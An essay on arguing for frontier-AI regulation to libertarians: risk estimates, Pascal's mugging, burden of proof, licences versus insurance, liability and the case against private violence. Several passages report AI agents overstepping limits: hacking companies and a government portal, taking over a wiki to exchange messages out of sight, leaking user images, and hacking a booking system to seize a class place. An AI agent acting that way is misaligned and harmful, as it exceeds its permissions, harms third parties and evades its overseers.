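| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not stated | 10% |
| Nine expert forecasters | AI kills most people | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills at least a tenth of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills everyone | 2100 | 0.38% |
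| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Less than 0.5% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Less than 5% |
| 272 experts (mean) | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of damage or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

The estimates differ partly because they address different questions. Somebody could consistently believe both the last figure and the superforecasters' 0.38%, since a $100 billion loss is far easier to imagine than extinction. Hubinger and the superforecasters do disagree, and there is no record of past extinctions that could settle the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

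A low forecast of catastrophe doesn't necessarily support leaving developers alone. One of Hanania's readers points out that a forecaster may give a low number because she expects governments to step in. Using her forecast to argue against intervention would then be like cancelling a vaccination campaign because doctors expect it to keep measles cases low.

Even the superforecasters' figures, which sceptics prefer, aren't negligible to someone who thinks in terms of rights. Taken at face value, they imply that a person who lived from 2023 to 2100 would have at least a 1 in 180 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. On the earlier road figures, an American would have about a 1 in 110 chance of dying in traffic over the same period. AI would therefore be more than half as dangerous to an American as traffic, and far fewer people are responsible for AI. However, the AI figure covers every system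 that anyone might build by 2100, and a single training run may account for very little of it.

An advocate also doesn't need a precise probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes but says that analysts have other ways of handling uncertainty. A simple one is to calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a restriction to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a year's delay led to the deaths of 500,000 patients but removed almost all the danger of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The delay saves lives on balance if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.5%. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 17% can therefore both accept the delay, although someone who thinks it is 0.1% will still refuse.

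Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection, which should appeal to libertarians, is that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a developer who starts a dangerous training run also acts on a controversial belief, namely that the danger is small enough to accept, and if that belief is wrong, other people will die. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks forecasts of AI doom are guesses, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. Someone can object to that even if they think the forecasts are worthless.

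The probabilities are indeed opinions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to charge developers for the risk, because the amount depends directly on the probability. It matters less to an argument that needs only a rough range, and it doesn't support the opposite opinion, that the risk is close to zero.

### "A tiny chance of a vast loss would justify anything"

At $14.2 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $114,000 trillion, more than a thousand years of the world's economic output. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy the world unless you give him $100,000, and you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can do it. The expected loss is about $114,000, so by a simple cost-benefit calculation you should pay him.

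Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a later story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. Broughel thinks advocates of AI regulation use the same trick when they treat any cost as acceptable if it reduces the remotest chance of extinction. He would demand empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed remedy would work. He expects most such arguments to fail this test, but accepts that if one passes, there may be good reasons to spend a great deal on reducing the danger.

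Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the severity of an outcome is very little evidence of its likelihood, and that people stop asking how likely an outcome is once extinction is one of the possibilities.

This is a good objection to anyone who argues that we must act because the chance of catastrophe isn't zero. When the probabilities are tiny, that argument also defeats itself, because nobody can rule out a one in a trillion chance that banning AI would destroy the world. Broughel, for example, mentions that the measures needed to enforce a ban could lead to a global totalitarian state.

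The objection that AI risk is a "Pascal's mugging", a demand justified only by a tiny chance of an enormous loss, works only if the chance really is tiny. People who take AI risk seriously mostly talk about chances of 1% or 10%, and nobody makes this objection when an engineer closes a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. A sceptic who thinks the chance is much smaller has to defend that estimate, and she has no better evidence than the advocate has.

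The Pascal's mugging objection also weakens the economic version of the advocate's argument much more than the rights version. Nozick's threshold doesn't depend on how many people are exposed, so a one in a trillion chance of death violates nobody's rights. A libertarian therefore already has a principle for rejecting Pascal's mugging, but the same principle would count a 1 in 100 chance of death as a serious wrong.

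Broughel writes that strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely as well as devastating and irreversible. For example, he thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. An advocate speaking to free-market readers can start from this concession, because the remaining disagreement is about whether a particular model poses such a risk.

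### "The costs are certain and the harm is conjecture"

Precaution can also lead to deaths. Golden rice is genetically modified to provide vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Broughel cites estimates that regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and says countless people died as a result. He concludes that no option is completely safe, and that restricting AI could also prevent inventions that would have saved lives.

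Adam Thierer, a free-market technology analyst whose work Broughel draws on, recommends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default and society deals with problems as they come up, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Frazier similarly wants governments to test a policy, measure the results and openly admit when it has failed.

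Broughel tries to show that waiting should be the default even for artificial general intelligence. He compares prevention, which usually means regulation, with resilience, which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. He finds resilience better in four of his eight scenarios and says either might be better in the other four. But this count is weak evidence unless the scenarios are equally likely and equally important. In two of the four scenarios where resilience is better, general AI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two no policy would work. Even where the risk is existential and prevention would be cheap, he calls the choice open, arguing that a ban might hold back careful developers and help rogue states or terrorists.

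The costs that critics of AI regulation treat as certain are mostly conjectural too. A developer certainly has to pay for the lawyers and tests that a new rule requires, but those sums are usually small beside the main loss critics have in mind, the cures and growth that AI would have brought. Those cures are forecasts about models that don't exist yet, and they often depend on the same assumption as the catastrophe, that AI will become far more capable than it is today. Someone who calls the danger speculative because such models may never exist should discount the cures for the same reason.

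Frazier is consistent, since he asks for humility about promises of utopia as well as warnings of doom. But his method of trying things and adjusting depends on surviving the mistakes. It would have worked for golden rice, because a government that delays a crop for too long can approve it later, but a catastrophe that killed most people might leave nobody to adjust anything.

A natural-rights libertarian can make a stronger objection, that stopping a developer by force is certain to interfere with its liberty and property, whether or not the cures materialize, while the developer may never hurt anyone. This is true, and weighing lost benefits doesn't answer it. The advocate has to return to whether exposing people to the risk itself violates their rights. If it does, they are wronged even if no one dies, and that wrong is as certain as the wrong to the developer.

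### "Markets would show it"

The economist Tyler Cowen asks people who expect a catastrophe why they don't bet on it. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, summarises his challenge as "why don't you short the market?" The Hindustan Times explains that if the pessimists are right, fear should start to affect prices before the disaster, so they could make money and gain credibility in the meantime. Cowen's colleague Alex Tabarrok once called such bets "a tax on bullshit", because people who have to pay for their mistakes are more careful about what they say.

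But betting against AI companies makes little sense for someone who expects AI to be either very profitable or deadly. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI company's shares will triple and a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If she sells $100 of shares short, she loses $200 in the first case, and in the second nobody is alive to pay or collect her winnings. She would do better to buy the shares, even though she fears what the company is doing.

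Caplan suggests in Bet On It that people who expect to die should be running up debts on every credit card they can get. Such borrowing makes sense only if doom is both likely and close. If someone believes there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, and can borrow at 20% a year and repay everything at the end, the chance of escaping the debt lowers her effective interest rate only to about 18.7%. Hardly anyone would borrow at that rate to pay for a holiday. But if someone says that everyone will almost certainly be dead within three years, Caplan can fairly ask why she is still saving for retirement.

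Interest rates are a better test, and Shapira seems to concede something to Cowen here. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. If everyone believed in a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade, rates might be about one percentage point higher. That is large enough to notice, but government borrowing or a boom in data centres could have the same effect. If everyone believed the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, the difference would be about 0.005 percentage points, too small to detect. Calm markets are therefore some evidence that investors don't share Hubinger's fears, but they can't show whether the risk is zero or 0.38%.

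The challenge is most reasonable for disasters that people would survive. Someone who expects a wave of AI hacking could buy shares in security companies or, as the Hindustan Times suggests, credit-default swaps on small banks, which pay out if the banks can't repay their debts. Some investors may already be doing this. Shares in CrowdStrike, a security company, more than doubled in six months and reached nearly 200 times its expected annual earnings. But a pessimist who is right about an attack but expects it a year too early may run out of money before it happens.

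Share prices also reflect only the losses that shareholders expect to bear. If Anthropic had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, its share price would reflect only the part that it might have to pay, so a high price doesn't show that other people are safe. The expected damage could lower the share prices of the banks and hospitals that would be harmed, but much of what people stand to lose, including their lives, has no share price.

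### Who has to prove what

Most libertarians think that anyone who wants to use force has to justify it. Broughel argues that a regulator must therefore show that the problem is real and widespread, explain what causes it and produce evidence for that explanation. For an existential danger, the regulator must also show that widespread, irreversible harm could happen and is fairly likely under certain conditions.

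Even *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on. A rule that requires complete proof before anyone intervenes may never allow intervention against the worst dangers, because the proof may arrive along with the catastrophe.

The opposite rule would require developers to prove that a model is safe before they train it, which nobody can do. Ball says he can't prove that AI won't kill everyone, although he doubts that it will. The first person to build a railway couldn't have proved that it would never cause a disaster either. Under this rule, anyone who could imagine a disaster could block any new technology. Warren's objection to forbidding procedures just because their reliability is unknown also applies here.

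In 1942, scientists on the atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set the whole atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it couldn't, and the first test went ahead three years later. Homeland Security News Wire cites this case in support of the sceptics, arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the people planning the explosion did the calculation themselves, without first requiring the rest of the world to prove the danger. AI developers have a harder task, because the bomb's designers could rely on known physics, while nobody has equations that predict what a new model will do.

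The earlier example of the tank of lead waste shows how the two sides could share the burden of proof. The family next door has to give a specific reason for concern, and the owner then has to answer it because he controls the tank and has the information. If the family simply dislikes tanks, a court should leave him alone. If they have seen the tank leak, the court can reasonably ask him for his inspection records, since they can't inspect the tank without trespassing. If he has no records, or the records show a crack, the court can order him to make the tank safe.

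English judges reasoned similarly in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The man couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, so the judges required the owner to show that he hadn't been careless. A follower of Rothbard, who wants proof beyond reasonable doubt, would object to presuming anything against a defendant. The advocate is asking that follower to go further and accept the judges' approach before anyone gets hurt, when the man in 1863 had already been injured.

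There are good reasons to make the developer answer once somebody has raised a specific concern. It knows more about its models than anyone else, can test them, and will keep the profits if all goes well. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all of the 24 risks, and rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable. A libertarian needn't accept their view of responsibility, but she already expects people who keep dangerous animals to know whether the cages are locked.

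Requiring a specific concern also protects the biology student and the amateur radio operator in the earlier example, because a hostile neighbour would have to point to something the student or operator had done.

Demanding a developer's test results also restricts it much less than forbidding it to train a model, so the demand should require less proof. Like the leak from the tank, the break-ins of 2026 give the victims, and others whose computers are similarly exposed, a specific reason to ask what the companies knew and how they will prevent more break-ins. To justify forbidding a training run because the model might cause extinction, an advocate would need evidence about that model, such as signs in testing that it was evading control. Most libertarians wouldn't accept a survey of worried experts as sufficient evidence, and they seem right not to.

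## Choosing a remedy that the premises support

A libertarian can agree that an AI company is endangering her and still reject the law an advocate wants her to support. Similarly, a woman whose neighbour plays the drums at three in the morning has a good complaint, but it doesn't entitle her to have drums banned throughout the town. The advocate has to show that the remedy follows from the premise the libertarian has accepted.

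### What each premise asks for

If a training run violates people's rights, the natural remedy is an injunction, in which a court orders a particular company to stop. The injunction binds only that company, the people seeking it have to prove their case, and it ends when the danger does. The law can also prohibit a whole class of acts, as it does with drunk driving, but only if nearly every act in the class is dangerous enough to violate someone's rights.

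If the complaint is that the company leaves a cost unpaid, the remedy is a charge or a requirement to carry insurance, and a company that has covered the full cost may go ahead. Mill's principle allows a wider range of rules, but his treatment of poisons suggests that society should choose the least restrictive one that works.

Three proposals show how much the premises differ. A frontier-model licence requires a company to get official permission before training any model above a certain size. A compulsory insurance rule lets a company train such a model if it has enough insurance or money of its own to cover a stated loss. An enforced halt bans everyone from training a model above that size, and the state punishes anyone who does.

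| Remedy | If the run violates rights | If the run leaves a cost unpaid | Under Mill's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model licence | Too broad, unless nearly every run it covers is very dangerous | Useful mainly where nobody can set a price | Acceptable if milder rules would fail |
| Compulsory insurance | Not enough for a very dangerous run | The best fit, up to the largest loss that insurers can cover | A good choice for disasters that most people would survive |
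| Enforced halt | Fits only if every run it covers violates rights | Fits only if no developer could pay the full price | A last resort, for as long as the danger lasts |

A licence is the hardest remedy to defend to a believer in natural rights. It requires every developer to ask permission, including those whose models endanger nobody, whereas an injunction requires the accuser to prove a case first. Such a libertarian might still accept a licence that covered only the largest models, if officials had to grant it unless they could point to a specific danger.

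Insurance doesn't satisfy a libertarian if a training run is very dangerous, because a promise to pay later doesn't give a company the right to risk people's lives now. But for risks too small to violate anyone's rights, Nozick considered letting people go ahead if they compensated anyone they injured. Compulsory insurance would ensure that companies could pay that compensation. So a libertarian can consistently support an injunction against a very dangerous model and compulsory insurance for a much less risky one.

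Economists usually prefer a charge to a ban, but in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), Martin Weitzman showed that a limit can work better if the regulator doesn't know what it will cost companies to comply and the damage rises steeply. Suppose a river can safely carry away 10 tonnes of waste a year, but 12 tonnes would poison the town. If the town charges for each tonne and cleaning costs more than it expected, the factories may pay the charge and dump 12 tonnes. A limit of 10 tonnes avoids this. An economist who thinks AI becomes much more dangerous beyond a certain point can therefore support a limit on training, although nobody knows where that point is.

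### The mildest rule that works

A follower of Mill has to compare the rules by their results. Suppose again that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people and that a cure made possible by the model would save 500,000 people a year. The table uses invented figures for how long each rule delays the cure and how much of the danger it removes. The last three columns give the average number of deaths, including patients who die waiting for the cure.

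| Rule | Delay | Share of the risk removed | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Compulsory safety tests | One month | Half | 92,000 | 542,000 | 5.04 million |
| Licence | Six months | 90% | 260,000 | 350,000 | 1.25 million |
| Halt | One year | 99% | 501,000 | 510,000 | 600,000 |

Compulsory tests are the best rule when the risk is 1 in 1,000, a licence when it is 1 in 100, and a halt when it is 1 in 10. At the lowest risk, the tests do only slightly better than no rule, so a small error in the assumptions could reverse the result. Accepting Mill's principle doesn't commit someone to a halt. An advocate of a halt also has to defend a high estimate of the danger and the claim that milder rules would leave too much of it.

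### Why Soares asks for a halt

Soares argued from free-market premises that AI companies must pay the people they endanger or stop. Yet he calls for states to enforce a worldwide shutdown until people understand what they are doing or have enhanced human abilities enough to do it properly.

Soares would still prefer the boycott, in which people would refuse to trade with a reckless company as they would with a thief. The company couldn't buy chips or electricity, and nobody would have to use force against it. But no such arrangement exists. He spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect governments to solve the problem, and he turned to them as a last resort when the research made too little progress. He still doesn't expect them to succeed, but he notes that alliances of states have done something similar with nuclear weapons.

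The halt Soares proposes therefore substitutes for a bill that nobody can collect. This is reasonable if the bill would have stopped every company anyway. The earlier bill of $600 billion would have stopped the riskier training run, but a large company could have paid the $60 million for the safer run, which a halt would also forbid. To justify a halt, Soares needs the further claim that every run it covers is very dangerous. He believes this, but a libertarian who accepts the rest of his argument may not.

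An anarcho-capitalist could accept the boycott and refuse to involve the state. But a single supplier willing to sell could defeat the boycott, and the more firms joined it, the more that supplier could charge.

### What people who forbid a risk must pay

Nozick's principle of compensation holds that people who forbid a risky act for their own security must sometimes compensate the person they stop. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might never have an accident but whose neighbours are safer if he doesn't drive. In a society built around the car, losing the right to drive is a serious disadvantage, so the people who forbid him to drive must make up for it.

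Suppose taxis cost the driver $6,000 a year and running a car would have cost him $4,000. His neighbours owe him about $2,000 a year, which lets him get around much as other people do. They don't have to make up for everything he loses, such as the pleasure of driving or the money he might have made as a racing driver.

Some libertarians object that if the neighbours have a right to stop him, they owe him nothing, and if they have no such right, paying him doesn't give them one. Nozick thought this too simple, because people might have a right to forbid something only on condition that they pay.

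Nozick's principle of compensation was meant for people barred from activities that almost everyone engages in, such as driving, because those activities are unusually dangerous when they do them. So he thought neighbours who stopped a manufacturer from using a very risky process owed it nothing. Training a frontier model looks much more like the risky process than like driving. A developer could reply that it is only running calculations on its own computers, which millions of people do every day. Nozick recognised that his principle depends on how we classify actions, but he had no complete method for classifying them. Even if the developer won this argument, it could probably claim very little, because a company that may still sell its existing models is no worse off than most other companies. The principle wouldn't compensate it for the profits it had hoped to make.

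Ordinary people would have a stronger claim to compensation if a ban applied to them. If a treaty forbade powerful home computers and this cost 100 million people $500 each, the people it protected would owe them $50 billion, or about $6 for everyone on Earth. An advocate who accepts Nozick's principle therefore has a reason to prefer a rule that affects a few large companies.

A halt would forbid companies to train models that might have led to a cure, but it wouldn't forbid patients to do anything, so on a strict reading of the principle, patients would be owed nothing. A law that kept patients from buying a medicine that AI had already helped to invent would be different, because it would restrict the patients themselves.

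This may be consistent, but it sounds heartless to tell a dying man that nobody owes him anything because the law acted on somebody else. Money couldn't make up for his death, and the advocate says the same about victims of a catastrophe. A believer in side constraints can answer that killing someone is different from failing to save him. An advocate who relies on results can't use that answer, and should count the patients' deaths as the table does. She could also support other ways to help them, such as more money for ordinary medical research or faster approval of new drugs. Libertarians have long wanted faster approval, and it needs no new tax.

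### Force against people who have harmed nobody

A state that bans training must ultimately use force against anyone who ignores the ban. It may fine the company, seize its chips and eventually imprison its managers, and a libertarian can object that these people have harmed nobody.

This is no longer true of the largest developers. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that OpenAI's agents hacked at least one company besides Hugging Face, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broke into a private Australian government portal for Medicare.

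But these incidents justify remedies for break-ins, such as compensation and an order to keep agents off the internet until the company can contain them, not force against a new company that has never broken into anything. A halt would also restrict chip sellers and data-centre owners, since the state would have to track where the chips went. The advocate can defend a halt only by showing that the training itself endangers people, and the objection applies in full wherever she can't.

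### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Bate uses Covid policy as a warning. He says governments justified extreme measures with worst-case models, treated dissent as immoral and let emergency rules become long-term policy. He thinks fear of AI could similarly lead to permanent central control of computing, research and information. He calls it a paradox that anyone who wants to restrain AI has to rely on governments and international bodies, because he thinks they have recently shown that they can't be trusted to use such power with restraint or give it back.

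His essay doesn't name a Covid measure that became permanent, and many Covid measures ended. The American government declared a public health emergency in January 2020 and ended it in May 2023. But that emergency lasted more than three years, and other examples support his argument better. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than forty years.

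Bate also argues that liability, competition and reputation correct private companies' mistakes, while governments can hide theirs or call them necessary. This is a fair reason to prefer private remedies for ordinary harms, but a weaker one for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

An advocate can meet part of the objection by limiting the law. It could expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it, apply only above a stated amount of computing power, and give officials no authority over what people say or publish. Legislatures may renew such laws out of habit, as the Iranian case suggests, but supporters would at least have to defend the law again. Soares's halt has no expiry date and would end only when somebody decided that people understood AI well enough. A libertarian has good reason to ask who would decide, and what evidence would persuade them to give up the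 power.

### Rules that protect the biggest companies

Suppose a licence costs $20 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is about 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, makes a similar complaint in CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*. He accuses people at OpenAI and close to Anthropic of funding campaigns for stronger regulation, and fears that a few companies and the government will end up controlling policy together. Lonsdale owns a small stake in Anthropic, so he could profit from the outcome he warns against, although his firm also invests in other technology companies. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports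 that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also opposes giving the developers an antitrust exemption or letting them write the rules.

Officials can also use their power for purposes unrelated to safety. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes how Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract unless the department promised not to use its models for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a threat to the supply chain, which would have forced businesses such as Amazon and Google to cut ties with it. A federal judge sided with Anthropic and called the government's conduct illegal retaliation. An official with the power to refuse Anthropic a licence could have punished it more easily, and in a way that might have been harder to challenge in court.

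This is a strong objection to a licence that leaves the decision to an official's judgment, but a weaker one to a licence with published tests, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Insurance has an advantage because a company that one insurer turns down can try another. But insurance can shut out small companies too. If the law required $10 billion of cover, hardly any start-up could afford it, and exempting small companies would defeat the purpose if they could train equally dangerous models.

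### A lead for less careful rivals

Reason also argues that a US moratorium on building new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed until national safeguards are in place, would give the country's rivals a dangerous advantage.

A natural-rights libertarian can dismiss foreign competition as an excuse. A robber doesn't gain a right to someone's wallet because another robber would otherwise take it. If training a model violates people's rights, a company must stop even if a foreign company will take its place.

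Consequentialists can't dismiss it so easily. Suppose an American training run has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the Americans stop, a less careful foreign company that would otherwise have stayed out might train a similar model, with a 1 in 50 chance of causing one. Stopping the American run reduces the danger only if the foreign company is less than 50% likely to step in. If it is 80% likely to, stopping raises the overall risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 62.

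For this reason, Soares wants an alliance of states rather than a halt in one country. LawAI has proposed using trade limits to get an agreement with China on the pace of AI development. This could answer the objection about rivals, but trade limits would also coerce merchants and customers who have nothing to do with AI. A worldwide agreement also worsens the fear of concentrated power. Someone who dislikes her country's rules can move to another country, or at least point to one with better rules, but she can do neither if every country has the same rules.

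### The dispute over liability in place of regulation

After the break-ins of 2026, several free-market supporters proposed making AI companies pay for the damage they do instead of regulating them. Lonsdale proposed this in an interview that the technology investor David Sacks shared in September. In *The Real AI Fear*, the columnist Kessler (2026) argued that liability pushes companies to be safe much more effectively than regulation.

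Kessler's example is self-driving cars. In 2024 BMW and Mercedes got approval in Germany for a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road until the car alerts them to take over. Both paused it in 2026 and went back to systems that the driver has to supervise. They blamed the cost, but Kessler is convinced they really switched because the carmaker would probably be liable for a crash under the first system and the driver under the second. If he is right, the threat of lawsuits stopped a product that regulators had approved. But a carmaker can pay for a crash and stay in business, so the example is little evidence of how liability would affect a company that might cause a loss many times its own value.

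Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees with Lonsdale that developers should pay for the damage they cause, but sees no reason why this should rule out regulation. Aviation has both, and he doesn't think flying would be safe without them. He also recounts a 2023 Senate hearing at which Hawley said that companies usually captured the agencies meant to control them, and asked why the law shouldn't simply let people sue. Marcus answered that a lawsuit could take ten years or more, and Hawley was surprised that the courts might be slower than Congress. Marcus also said that nobody knew how some of the existing laws applied to AI.

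Marcus is right that a country can have both liability and regulation, but most libertarians would want a reason to add regulation to liability. The strongest reason depends on the size of the loss. Someone who accepts only the premise about unpaid costs can support liability alone for a $10 million theft, because the company can pay for it, and still want a rule that applies in advance when the loss would be a catastrophe the company couldn't pay for.

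People who prefer liability also disagree about whether it should be strict or based on negligence, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies as a core dispute. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* compares a company under strict liability to a tiger's owner, who has to pay if it bites a neighbour, however well he trained or guarded it. It adds that lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation in its early days. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications. He also points out that tort law, under which people sue for injuries, will largely govern frontier AI as long as regulation remains weak.

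According to MeriTalk, Hawley's bill would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so this standard is surprisingly lenient from a property-rights view. Rothbard thought a person who invades another's property should pay for the damage however careful he was. On that view, a company whose agents break into a hospital's computers owes the hospital damages whether or not the company was reckless.

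Libertarians must also decide whether to blame the company or its customer, a question raised in the title of a Cato writer's letter to the Washington Post, *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?* (Londono, 2026). Axios describes a small example from Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another customer's place. A libertarian who holds each person responsible for his own acts has to decide whose act this was. The developer didn't know about the class, but the man didn't ask the agent to hack anything, so it makes more sense to blame the company that built an agent that would break in.

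Some opponents of regulation don't want strong liability rules either. Frazier supports a federal moratorium because a patchwork of state liability rules could hold back innovation and hurt small developers. LawAI replies that Frazier underestimates the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. There are also principled reasons to worry about lawsuits. Reason (2025) reports that the AI LEAD Act, an earlier Hawley bill, would let people sue over emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior". Neither is an invasion of person or property in Rothbard's sense, and a vague right to sue can restrict a company as much as a regulator can.

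Still, anyone who offers liability as an alternative to regulation has agreed that developers owe something to the people they harm. An advocate can ask such an opponent whether he would also make developers carry insurance or pay for near misses. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law needs three changes before it can hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. If the opponent accepts such changes, the two sides disagree only about means. If he rejects them all, the right to sue that he offers victims of a catastrophe would be worth almost nothing to them.

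### Why self-defence does not justify private attacks

Even if building dangerous AI is aggression, individuals may not attack the builders themselves in self-defence. Anyone who publicly calls AI development aggression should say this clearly, because someone might otherwise conclude that they may.

One of Soares's readers thought that if your neighbour stacks dynamite beside your house, on his own side of the boundary, and starts laying a fuse, you don't have to wait until he lights it to defend yourself. He thought the same principle might apply to someone who meant no harm but was building a homemade nuclear reactor without proper precautions. But he thought you should take your evidence to other people first, ideally to a court, and that for now the only real way to apply the principle to AI was to persuade people.

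The usual requirements for defensive force lead to the same conclusion. The first is imminence, meaning that the attack is about to happen and there is no time to get help. Bob with a lit match meets this requirement, but a company that spends months training a model doesn't, because courts and legislatures have time to act. Someone who says that it will soon be too late is proposing a preventive attack, and that reasoning would let anyone attack anyone they feared.

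Force must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative exists, and it must have a real prospect of preventing the harm. People can still sue, vote, publish evidence and refuse to work for the companies. An attack on one company would leave its rivals free to continue. The reader expected such an attack to delay that company only slightly, discredit everyone who shared the attacker's concern and push developers to hide their work.

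The third requirement, proportionality, limits how much force a defender may use and whom he may use it against. A cleaner or a security guard at an AI company isn't attacking anyone, and the engineers may sincerely believe that they are making the world safer. An attacker can't justify hurting them by multiplying a small chance of success by 8 billion lives, because that is Pascal's mugging again, and side constraints rule it out however large the number is.

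Finally, the accused is entitled to a fair procedure. In a dispute this uncertain, nobody should act as accuser, judge and police officer at once. If only one person in a million wrongly decided that he had the right to attack, there would be 8,000 attackers worldwide, each acting on his own estimate of the danger. Rothbard's strict standard of proof would apply even to an anarcho-capitalist who doesn't recognise the state's courts, and if he used force against an innocent person, he would become an aggressor himself.

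Nozick's theory of risk particularly undermines the case for violently attacking an AI company. Nozick used it to argue that a protection agency may stop people from enforcing their own rights, because a private enforcer with an unreliable procedure might punish the innocent. If people may forbid a company to endanger them by training a model, they may for the same reason forbid someone who believes AI is dangerous to endanger them by using a bomb to stop the training.

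The 2026 post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* states the practical conclusion in its title. A law applies to every developer, including ones that no attacker has heard of. Developers can know in advance what it forbids and can challenge the evidence, and legislators can repeal it if the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. States can also make agreements with each other, which is the only way suggested so far to keep the work from moving to another country when one country halts it.

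## Putting the argument to a libertarian audience and measuring the response

An advocate can use Rothbard's and Nozick's books to work out how each would answer her argument. But most people who call themselves libertarians have never set out a theory of rights, so she can't assume they reason as Rothbard did.

### What psychologists know about libertarians

*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) is the largest study of how libertarians think about morality. It draws on about 158,000 Americans who filled in questionnaires on YourMorals.org between 2007 and 2011, of whom 11,994 called themselves libertarians. Most people took only one or two questionnaires; 8,539 libertarians answered the one about harm and fairness, but only 445 answered the one about reactance, the tendency to resent pressure and restrictions.

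The table shows how many standard deviations the average libertarian scored above or below the average liberal and conservative. Two groups that differ by 0.2 overlap almost completely, while a difference of 2.56 means that nearly every liberal scores below the average libertarian.

| Measure | Compared with liberals | Compared with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Economic liberty | +2.56 | +0.52 |
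| Liberty to live as one likes | +0.81 | +1.19 |
| Concern about harm | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| Sympathy for people in trouble | −0.91 | −0.44 |
| Reactance | +0.43 | +0.65 |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | +0.17 | +0.54 |
| Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several | +0.23 | +0.41 |

An advocate can still start from Mill despite libertarians' low score for harm, because the score measures something different from his principle. One of the questions asks how much it matters, in judging right and wrong, whether someone suffered emotionally. Mill's principle is closer to a statement in the liberty questionnaire, that everyone should be free to do as they choose as long as they don't infringe on the equal freedom of others. Libertarians scored higher than both other groups on the scale that includes this statement. So an advocate has reason to talk about what one person may do to another,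 and less reason to open with the victims' suffering.

Reactance could help or hurt the argument. A reader who hates interference may be angry that a company is gambling with his life without asking him, but he may be just as angry at the official who wants to stop it.

The last row is surprising because Nozick's side constraints forbid sacrificing one person for others. But most of the difference between libertarians and liberals disappears when only men are compared, and about 80% of the libertarians were men, compared with half of the liberals. Libertarians still leaned against the sacrifice when it meant pushing someone to their death.

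The participants were volunteers, and most of the results rely on their own descriptions of themselves. Iyer and colleagues point out that the meaning of "libertarian" can change over time, and the data are now more than fifteen years old. The big differences on harm and liberty are probably real, because they hold for men and women separately and for people who found the website in different ways. Small differences, such as the 0.17 difference in enjoyment of hard thinking, are a poor basis for writing a message.

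### What the polls leave out

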